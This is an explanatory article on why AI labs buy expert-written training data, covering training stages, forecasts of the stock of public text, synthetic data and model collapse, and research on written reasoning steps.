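# Why AI labs pay human experts for training data

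## How language models are trained, and the case for paying experts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that build the most capable ones, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called AI labs. At first the labs trained their models mainly on text that people had already published, such as web pages, books and program code. They still use that text, but they now also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to produce training material by writing worked solutions and standards for good work, creating tasks, and judging a model's answers.

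Most of these experts work by the hour for data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit them and sell their work to the labs. A Rutgers University account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol describes this as a new gig economy for experts. Mercor told Fast Company Middle East in late 2025 that it was paying out more than $1.5 million a day, at an average above $85 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

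A former journalist who goes by Katya describes the work in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the client cancelled the project within days.

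### The training stages

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. On average it is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is about 1,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers begin with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values, and feed it a huge body of text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens before it) over the whole text. The text itself supplies the right answer at each step, so ordinary published writing can serve as training data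 without anyone labelling it.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training data for the company's Claude Opus 5 model contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The listed sources include crawled web pages, licensed and private datasets, chats from users who allow it, physical texts the company acquired, and synthetic data, which a model writes instead of a person.

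Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, describes as having "knowledge without behavior". A base model given a medical question may well continue with three more questions, because forum pages often do. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model answer, reason and act as they want.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, which a person or another model has to write.

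In preference feedback, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person only has to pick the best one. In the standard procedure described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty that keeps the main model from drifting too far from where it started. Anthropic still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

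In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The last step of the preference procedure is one example. Reinforcement learning data consist of tasks and a way to score them, so nobody has to write example answers. When a program can compute the score, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running software tests, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

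A common version of the method compares each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, and training pushes the model towards what it did in the two correct attempts. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is why *What Broke & Why* warns that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Earlier training has to make the model capable of reaching the right answer at least some of the time.

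In a post reproduced on the blog Limboy, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares training a language model to working through a school textbook. Pretraining is like reading the explanatory chapters, supervised fine-tuning is like studying the worked problems, and reinforcement learning is like doing the exercises that have only a final answer at the back of the book.

Leading labs do not publish how much data goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, for its open model Olmo 3, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these amounts for the version that reasons before it answers:

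| Stage | What one item of data is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | running text | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | a request and an answer to imitate | about 2.3 million examples |
| Preference feedback | a request, a better answer and a worse one | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | a task and a way to score it | about 100,000 tasks |

Pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training the larger model. The small datasets used at the end still improved the model's results. On a 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference training, 72.5% after reinforcement learning, and 78.1% after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

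### One question in five forms

An invented case shows what an expert might contribute at each stage. Late in the evening, a father writes to a medical chatbot about his two-year-old son, who weighs 12 kg and has a fever. An hour ago he gave the boy 7.5 ml of paracetamol syrup, as the family doctor had prescribed, but the boy's temperature is still 38.9°C. He asks whether he can give more.

Pretraining uses web pages, such as a hospital's page on fever in children that gives the usual interval between doses and lists warning signs. The hospital's staff wrote it for parents, not to train a model. The model learns the facts by predicting the page's words, but the page doesn't show how a doctor decides that a particular child can stay at home.

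A paediatrician whom a vendor pays to write an answer can also write down her reasoning. The prescription is 15 mg per kilogram, so the 12 kg boy needs 180 mg. The syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so 7.5 ml is the right dose, and she drops her suspicion that the father misread the bottle. An hour is too soon for a second dose. The boy's temperature worries her less than his behaviour, so she needs to find out whether he is drinking, breathing easily and waking normally. Then she writes the reply. Her notes are a reasoning trace, a written record of the steps that lead to an answer, including wrong turns and checks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce both the notes and the reply, including any mistakes she makes in either.

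Choosing between two answers takes her far less time. One reply from the model lists meningitis and sepsis among the causes of fever and tells the father to go to hospital at once. The other confirms the dose, tells him to wait, and lists the signs that would mean calling a doctor that night. She picks the second, calmer reply. The lab now has the question, both replies and her choice, but not her reasons or how much better she thought that reply was. If it is also the longer one, a reward model may learn to favour length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and the biases of individual judges among the superficial features that such models pick up.

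She reduces the case to arithmetic so that the answer can be checked. A child weighs 12 kg, the prescription is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. How many millilitres make one dose? A program can compare any number of the model's answers with the correct one, 7.5, using very little computation. But a model could get this right every time and still terrify the father. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), attributes AI's fast progress in programming to the same ease of checking, because a software test either passes or fails, while the quality of writing is much harder to judge.

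The last form is a task with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The task is the father's message as he wrote it, and the paediatrician's rubric might look like this:

| The reply … | Weight |
|---|---|
| says not to give another dose yet, and when the next one may follow | 5 |
| names signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing | 5 |
| asks whether the boy has had any other medicine containing paracetamol | 4 |
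| explains that a fever one hour after a dose is not in itself alarming | 3 |
| uses plain, calm language | 2 |

A judge model, itself a language model, reads an answer, decides which criteria on the list it meets, and turns the result into a score for reinforcement learning. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians wrote similar rubrics and weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 by its clinical importance. A second clinician then looked for missing criteria and badly set weights. Gunjal and colleagues, of the data vendor Scale AI, point out that a task with a checkable answer can be treated as having a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics therefore extend reinforcement learning to work that has no one correct result, such as an advertisement or a financial analysis. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars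 in total to write such standards.

Only the web page existed before anyone set out to train a model. The other four forms must be made on purpose, but not necessarily by a doctor or even a person. Olmo 3 learned from reasoning traces that other models wrote. Ettinger and colleagues built its preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between answers, taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a tiny model of the same family. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It doesn't explain how the stronger model gained its ability, but it does mean that a lab can need worked answers without needing experts to write them.

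### The argument as five claims

A data vendor makes the fullest case for buying from experts, in AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*. AfterQuery has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Its argument, with the addition of a promise about the future that other sellers make more loudly, comes apart into five claims:

1. Useful public text is running short.
2. Published text omits much of the reasoning behind it.
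3. Experts can supply what is missing.
4. The gain is worth the price.
5. The need will last.

Any of these can be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own test, and the tests follow in turn.

As evidence of the shortage, AfterQuery cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that high-quality public text will run out around 2028. Running out would not force labs to hire doctors, since they might train repeatedly on the same text or have models write more of it. But even if the web could supply enough text for decades, more hospital pages about fever might still not contain what the paediatrician thought before she replied.

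AfterQuery emphasizes that omission more than the shortage. It argues that a public code repository holds the finished program but leaves out the three hours an engineer spent ruling out two wrong explanations for a bug. Research papers leave out the failed experiments, and a medical chart records the diagnosis without the alternatives the clinician rejected. AfterQuery offers these as illustrations and gives no measurements. Textbooks and discussion forums do show people's reasoning, so experiments are needed to determine how much of it the public record lacks.

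Experts may not be able to write down the missing reasoning either. AfterQuery itself describes laboratory skills that people acquire only at the bench. There is better evidence that experts can judge work done by other people or by a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed the maintainers of several software projects AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, and they saw faults that the tests had missed. METR did not test whether training on such verdicts improves a model.

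AfterQuery reports that physicians earn around $200 an hour at Mercor. If the paediatrician needs two hours for her notes and her reply, that one example costs $400 before the vendor adds its margin. At that rate, 2.3 million examples, as many as Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning, would cost about $920 million, while Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their larger model at roughly $2.75 million. The case for paying experts therefore holds only if a small amount of their work improves a model substantially. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that most recent improvements came from training techniques that use smaller datasets made by specialists. It also cites rough estimates that labs were spending over $10 billion a year on training data, but cautions that no good statistics exist.

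AfterQuery treats such spending as evidence that expert data is valuable, citing the $14.3 billion that Meta paid for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. But buyers pay based on what they expect to gain, and labs can overpay or buy because their rivals do. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the expert data, then compare the gain with what the same money would achieve if spent on computing or synthetic data.

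Sources differ most on how long labs will need experts. The introduction to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside the expert network training every frontier AI model* describes "unlimited demand for human expertise". The guest is Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, which sells expert data, and a notice on the page warns that the host may be an investor in the companies discussed. Longreads carries the opposite prediction, that each job will last only until machines can mimic it, and that people will eventually run out of skills to sell because expertise takes years to acquire. AfterQuery quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as it becomes more accurate. This fits either forecast, since labs may then need better experts to find the mistakes, or may reach a point where no expert can.

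## How much human text there is, and when it may run out

Whether labs are running short of useful public text depends on how much of it people have written and how fast the labs' demand grows. Demand grows because larger models need more text to make good use of their size.

### Why larger models need more text

Until 2022, developers mostly made their models bigger without adding much training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that this wasted computing power. A team at the AI lab DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find which combination predicted text best for a given amount of computing power. They concluded that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of tokens. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as the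 earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 140 billion parameters would need 2.8 trillion tokens and four times as much computing, because computing grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. The need for text therefore grows with the square root of computing, so a lab with 100 times the computing needs about ten times the text.

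The number 20 comes from a formula for the model's average prediction error, which researchers call the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger N means a smaller D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split. In experiments α and β are almost equal, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters about (B/A)^(1/α) for any budget. With α at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

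Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less each time someone uses it, so a developer who expects many users will accept a more expensive training run to get a good one. This practice, called overtraining, uses up text faster than the Chinchilla rule implies.

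### Epoch AI's forecasts

In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI compared this growing demand with the supply of text in *Will we run out of ML data?* They predicted that models would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their median dates were early 2024 and mid-2024, depending on whether they projected demand from available computing power or from past growth in datasets. They expected low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic because they had not allowed for major advances in data efficiency. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

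The team revised the forecast in June 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that a single training run will first use all of this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

*Will we run out of data?* estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page in Common Crawl, an open archive of scraped web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token takes up about four bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gave a median of 510 trillion for the indexed web.

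The team made two adjustments to this raw stock to estimate the effective stock. First, much web text doesn't improve a model. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Second, developers can train on the same text several times. The team assumed that repetition could multiply the stock by at least three, and capped the gain at five because further passes waste too much computing. In round numbers, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and counting that three times gives an effective stock of 300 trillion, of which only about a third is distinct text.

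The datasets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The team averaged this trend with a projection based on future computing power and the 20-token rule. They expected the stock of text to grow by between 0% and 10% a year. If demand grew 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large would last only about two and a half years longer, so errors in its estimated size have a limited effect on when the text runs out.

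The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 because the researchers changed what they counted as usable. In 2022 they had assumed that high-quality data was about half scraped web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total. Later experiments by others showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Counting repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, which accounts for most of the increase to the new figure.

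The 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues was about right on when a model would pass the 10 trillion mark, but that mark wasn't a limit. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

The date also depends on how much labs overtrain. In the 2024 forecast, fivefold overtraining brings it forward to 2027 and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI considered it plausible that training runs would exhaust general public text before 2027.

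### "Peak data" and the training sets since

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He compared web text to fossil fuel. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected pretraining in its current form to end, because computing keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He also said that the industry had now run out of data, but a press account that Low (2024) reposted says he added that existing data could still take AI further. His argument is mainly about growth, and it agrees with Epoch AI's on that point.

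Training sets kept growing after he spoke. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give figures for two of the largest Chinese open models, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) give them for three other models. The totals are only roughly comparable because developers split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens, for example, would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods its developers tried. The figures for Mellum2 and A.X K2 also include text that models wrote.

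| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Compared with 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 5.9 trillion | 2% |
| Mellum2 | 2026 | 10.6 trillion | 4% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 3% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

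DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal about a ninth of the effective stock, or a third of the distinct text in it. That is fewer than the 2024 forecast would suggest. If the largest disclosed dataset had grown 2.4-fold a year from the size of Llama 3's, it would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by 2026.

The leading American labs don't disclose the exact sizes of their training datasets, so outsiders estimate them from the computing used in training. If C is the number of operations in a training run, the Chinchilla rule gives a dataset of √(20C/6) tokens, the formula that Villalobos and colleagues used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which implies 41 trillion tokens. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which implies just under 58 trillion. These estimates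 are rough. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the figure would rise to almost 130 trillion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all distinct usable text. Any computing that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining would lower the figure.

As of December 2026, public human text has not run out, but it is growing by at most 10% a year, while labs have been more than doubling the amount they use each year. A lab that started from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 and kept to the historical trend would pass 100 trillion before the end of 2027 and 300 trillion around the end of 2028. The most secretive labs may be closer to the limit, but nobody outside them can tell.

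Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total suggests. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share applies to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, fewer than 7 trillion are in Chinese, before filtering. Access can also shrink. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, that website owners blocked AI companies from a quarter of high-quality sources between 2023 and 2024.

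### Ways to stretch the supply

A lab that has used all the available text can still make its models larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that growing a model on a fixed dataset could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing before the gains level off. But most effort goes into getting more out of existing text or finding more.

The cheapest method is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, useful gains continued until about 16 passes, and they had ended by 40. In a simple model of this decline, each further pass is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before. If δ were 0.9, four passes would be worth 3.4 times the original text, and even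 endless repetition would never be worth more than ten times.

Newer experiments are less favourable to heavy repetition. The 2023 law predicts that the loss levels off, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it starts to rise again after too many passes. By then the model is fitting the repeated text at the expense of text it has not seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that this penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and is steeper for larger models and smaller amounts of distinct text. Epoch AI's allowance of up to five passes may therefore be too generous for the largest models, although those models also train on the most distinct text.

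Training methods can reduce the penalty a little. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly masked parts of the text during training and estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that gain would cover less than four months of growth.

Selecting better text has helped more in the past. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the newer text collections, a model needed a twelfth of the computing to reach the same score, while with the newer designs it still needed a little over a quarter. Patel and Han doubt that the gain carries over fully to large models, which can train on mediocre text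 without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves a lab with so little text that it has to train on the same text dozens of times.

Labs can buy text that isn't freely available. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Google have signed licensing deals worth millions of dollars with platforms and publishers, and Fortune (2024) names Reddit forums and news outlets among the sources. Anthropic's disclosure for Claude Opus 5 mentions physical texts that the company acquired, which suggests it scanned them. But books add little volume, so their value must lie in what they contain. A book of 90,000 words comes to about 120,000 tokens, so matching DeepSeek's training set would take more than 270 million of them.

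Private writing is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of text. But they calculate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that labs could use it. People did not expect anyone to train a model on their messages, so doing so would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also probably lower in quality than web pages, and competing companies hold it.

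Images and video are another source of training data. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. It is unclear whether images and video can replace text, partly because there is no agreed way to convert a picture into an equivalent number of words. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that existing images and video could not prevent a shortage. In 2025 it concluded that they might expand the stock of data tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does.

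### Text written by models

Synthetic text has no obvious limit on volume. By early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. For training, developers often have a model rewrite existing human text. For example, a model could turn the hospital's page on fever into a dialogue between a parent and a nurse, or a list of questions with answers. The model in training then gets the same facts in new words, which may avoid some of the harm of repeating one page. In their technical report, Kimi K2's developers describe synthetic data as a way to get more out of the high-quality tokens available, and cite the growing scarcity of good human data as a reason.

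Such text now makes up a large part of some training sets. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text, about a quarter of the total. The other collections, more than 16 terabytes, contain worked mathematics, program code with reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. Mellum2's developers had models summarise code, translate it between programming languages and write tests for it, and they report that this complements real code well, particularly in smaller models. A.X K2's developers generated new text with their own models and with other companies' stronger open models, so its pretraining includes distillation.

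The best-known objection is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2023; *Nature*, 2024) trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that the text grew more uniform and less realistic with each generation. This is partly due to sampling. Suppose that one in 1,000 web pages about fever in children mentions Kawasaki disease, a rare cause. A model that has learned this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new pages has a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease. If it never does, a second model trained only on those pages cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

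The loss in this example depends on throwing the original pages away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse does not follow when developers keep the human text and add model-written text to it. Villalobos and colleagues are more guarded, writing that mixing in human text mitigates the problem "to some extent". They also point to another safeguard, checking what the model writes. Synthetic data has worked best in coding and mathematics because a program can test the code or verify the answer and discard the failures. Checking is harder in medicine or law, where a wrong paragraph may look just like a right one.

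What labs do in 2026 fits the idea that collapse is a risk to manage. DeepSeek's developers filter mass-produced and templated pages out of their web data, citing model collapse as the reason. Other labs deliberately add synthetic text generated under their own control. Neither practice shows how far synthetic text can replace human text at the largest scale. Patel and Han called this a crucial question in September 2026. They did not test it, but said they had no particular reason to expect the gains to be small. *AI in 2030* forecasts more confidently that there will be enough data of some kind to continue current trends until 2030, as long as either synthetic or visual data proves worthwhile.

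### The cost of writing the text by hand

Labs could also pay people to write more text. Suppose an expert writes 1,000 tokens an hour and earns $50 an hour. A trillion tokens would then take a billion hours and cost $50 billion. That is a year of full-time work for 500,000 people, at 2,000 hours each, and it would add about 1% to the distinct usable text in Epoch AI's estimate. Writing as much text as DeepSeek used would cost $1.65 trillion. The assumed pay is low. Mercor's average is more than $85 an hour, which would raise the cost of a trillion tokens to at least $85 billion.

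Villalobos and colleagues made a similar calculation for ordinary writers. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Each word costs much less than in the expert case because the calculation assumes that people earn little and type without pausing to think. The team still thought this was an unlikely way to supply text for general pretraining, but that it might be valuable on a small scale for certain types of data.

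Paying experts to write training text is much more practical for the later training stages than for pretraining. Labs spend roughly $10 billion a year on training data. At $50 per 1,000 tokens, that would buy 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek's pretraining text. But the same 200 billion tokens would make up 200 million expert answers of 1,000 tokens each, almost 90 times the number of examples used for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

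## What published text leaves out of the reasoning behind it

An expert's answer can be worth far more than a web page of the same length only if it contains something web pages lack. The usual explanation is that it contains the reasoning behind a result, such as a mathematician's failed attempts at a proof or the clauses lawyers struck out of a contract.

Researchers described how published text omits reasoning before AfterQuery used the point to argue for expert data. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Quiet-STaR* that reasoning is implicit in almost all written text, for instance in the steps that a proof skips. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) wrote more specifically in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that textbooks "contain advanced proofs but not the full thought process of deriving these proofs".

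Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a finite set of points, no three of which lie on the same straight line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise about it until it meets another point. The line then turns clockwise about that point until it meets the next, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that, with a suitable starting point and line, every point is used as a pivot infinitely often.

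The solution takes a few sentences. A line that starts with about half the points on each side keeps that balance as it turns. Any other point also has a line through it that halves the set. At some moment the turning line is parallel to that line, and because both halve the set, they must be the same line.

Each step of the solution is easy to follow, but the solution doesn't explain why anyone would think of halving the set. Most contestants tried standard tools, such as the outline around the outermost points, and failed. The few who succeeded experimented until they saw a pattern. According to Xiang and colleagues, the solution is easy to find online, but there is almost no discussion of why the standard tools fail.

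They make an exception for simple problems. A textbook's solution to a school algebra exercise shows the steps in the order a person would take them, so a model can learn the method by imitating it. On harder problems, people search for an answer and then write it up as if they had known the steps from the start. They argue this from examples and did not count how often published solutions leave out the search.

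### Why the reasoning is missing

Some steps are missing because nobody wrote them down, like the paediatrician's check of the feverish boy's dose. A lab could pay her to record it, and a model might also be able to reconstruct it from her reply.

Organizations record other steps of the reasoning but keep them private. Law firms have annotated drafts, software companies have records of bugs and rejected fixes, and hospitals have notes from case discussions. To use this material, a lab needs permission more than new writing. It might license the files, although patients and clients would have strong grounds to object.

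Experts also have skills they cannot easily put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A paediatrician may see that a child is seriously ill before she can say what she noticed. If a lab asks for her reasoning, she may give a tidy justification that played no part in her decision.

Most of the research covers steps that nobody wrote down, and nearly all of it is about mathematics. It gives little idea of how much reasoning is kept in private files, or how much experts cannot put into words.

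### Why written steps help a model

A language model does about the same amount of computing for every token it writes. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, whether the token completes a common phrase or gives the result of a long calculation. The model can do more computing for a hard question only by writing more tokens before it answers.

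Take the sum 29 + 57. A model that answers at once has to write the tens digit first, but whether that digit is 7 or 8 depends on the carry from 9 + 7, which it hasn't written yet. It must work out both columns within a single step. If it may write notes first, it can do what children learn at school:

1. 9 + 7 = 16, so the last digit is 6 and 1 carries over.
2. 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the first digit is 8.
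3. The answer is 86.

Each line now needs only one small addition, and the model can read the carry on the page. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues called such notes a scratchpad and trained models to write them. Sufficiently large models learned to add numbers of up to eight digits with a scratchpad, but even the largest model tested never learned to do so when answering directly. The scratchpad also helped with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the training examples. On a test of evaluating polynomials, writing out the steps raised a trained model's score from 31.8% to 50.7%. A larger model with no such training, given only four examples in its prompt, improved from 8.8% to 20.1%.

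With very little training data, though, training on written steps could make a model less accurate. Nye and colleagues also asked models to predict the output of short programs that people had written. After training on just 374 programming tasks, a model that traced each program line by line got 5% right, while one that answered directly got 10% right. Tracing helped once the team added more training programs, including some that a model had written.

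Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the training and instead put eight worked problems, with their reasoning written out, in front of the question. The model then reasoned in the same way. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replies 27 when the example in the prompt gives only an answer, but when the example shows its steps, the model subtracts 20 from 23, adds 6 and gets 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, showing the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest models but didn't help small ones.

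Two variations helped explain the result. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, it did no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the model had to write useful steps before answering.

Eight examples are far too few to teach a model how to solve word problems. They can only have shown it what form the answer should take, so the model must already have learned to reason in steps from its pretraining text. The experiment counts against any strong claim that published text leaves out the reasoning behind it.

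Writing out every step does not always make a method learnable, either. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a researcher wrote programs that solve several kinds of puzzle, then trained a model on text showing the programs' steps, including rejected attempts. The model matched the programs almost exactly on arithmetic and lookup puzzles. On cryptarithms (sums in which symbols stand for digits), the program solved 71% by trial and error, and the model fell far short of that. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that long notes are also hard for a model to use reliably.

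### A formula for unwritten thoughts

Researchers express the missing-reasoning claim with a short formula. Let x be the text so far, y the text that follows, and z a thought that the writer had in between but left out. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The probability of the next piece of text is a sum over every thought the writer might have had. Each term is the probability of that thought times the probability that it would lead to this text.

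Suppose a hospital record describes a two-year-old with a fever (x) and then says "sent home" (y). The doctor's unrecorded thought (z) was either that the boy looked well or that his breathing worried her. If the first thought has a probability of 80% and leads to "sent home" 95% of the time, while the second leads to it 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. A model trained on many such records can learn that doctors send 78% of these children home, but not that the decision depended on the child's breathing.

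The same numbers show why someone might recover the thought afterwards. The case in which the boy looked well contributes 0.76 of the 0.78, so anyone who reads that the doctor sent him home can be 97% sure that she thought he looked well. Guessing a thought from its result is often easier than having the thought, which is why a model can fill in z.

A model that fills in the missing reasoning is still guessing, and its version may be cleaner than the reasoning the writer followed. Xiang and colleagues use a longer version of the formula, in which a person has a series of thoughts before writing any of the solution. Some of those thoughts lead nowhere, and the finished solution gives few clues to what they were.

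### Filling in the thoughts by machine

Researchers have mostly had models write the missing reasoning, because paying people to write it is expensive. Wei and colleagues noted that large sets of good explanations are costly to collect. Zelikman and colleagues added that human explanations offer no clear way to handle problems too hard for the people writing them.

"Quiet-STaR" describes a way for a model to learn which thoughts are useful. The researchers continued training Mistral 7B, an existing open model, on web pages. After every token, the model wrote several short thoughts and then predicted the next words. Training made a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the real next words by more than the other thoughts did. Nobody had to specify what a good thought was, because the thoughts were scored against the text of the web page.

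After training on technical and mathematical pages, the model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. It had no practice on either test. After training on ordinary web pages instead, it reached only 8.1% and 42.6%.

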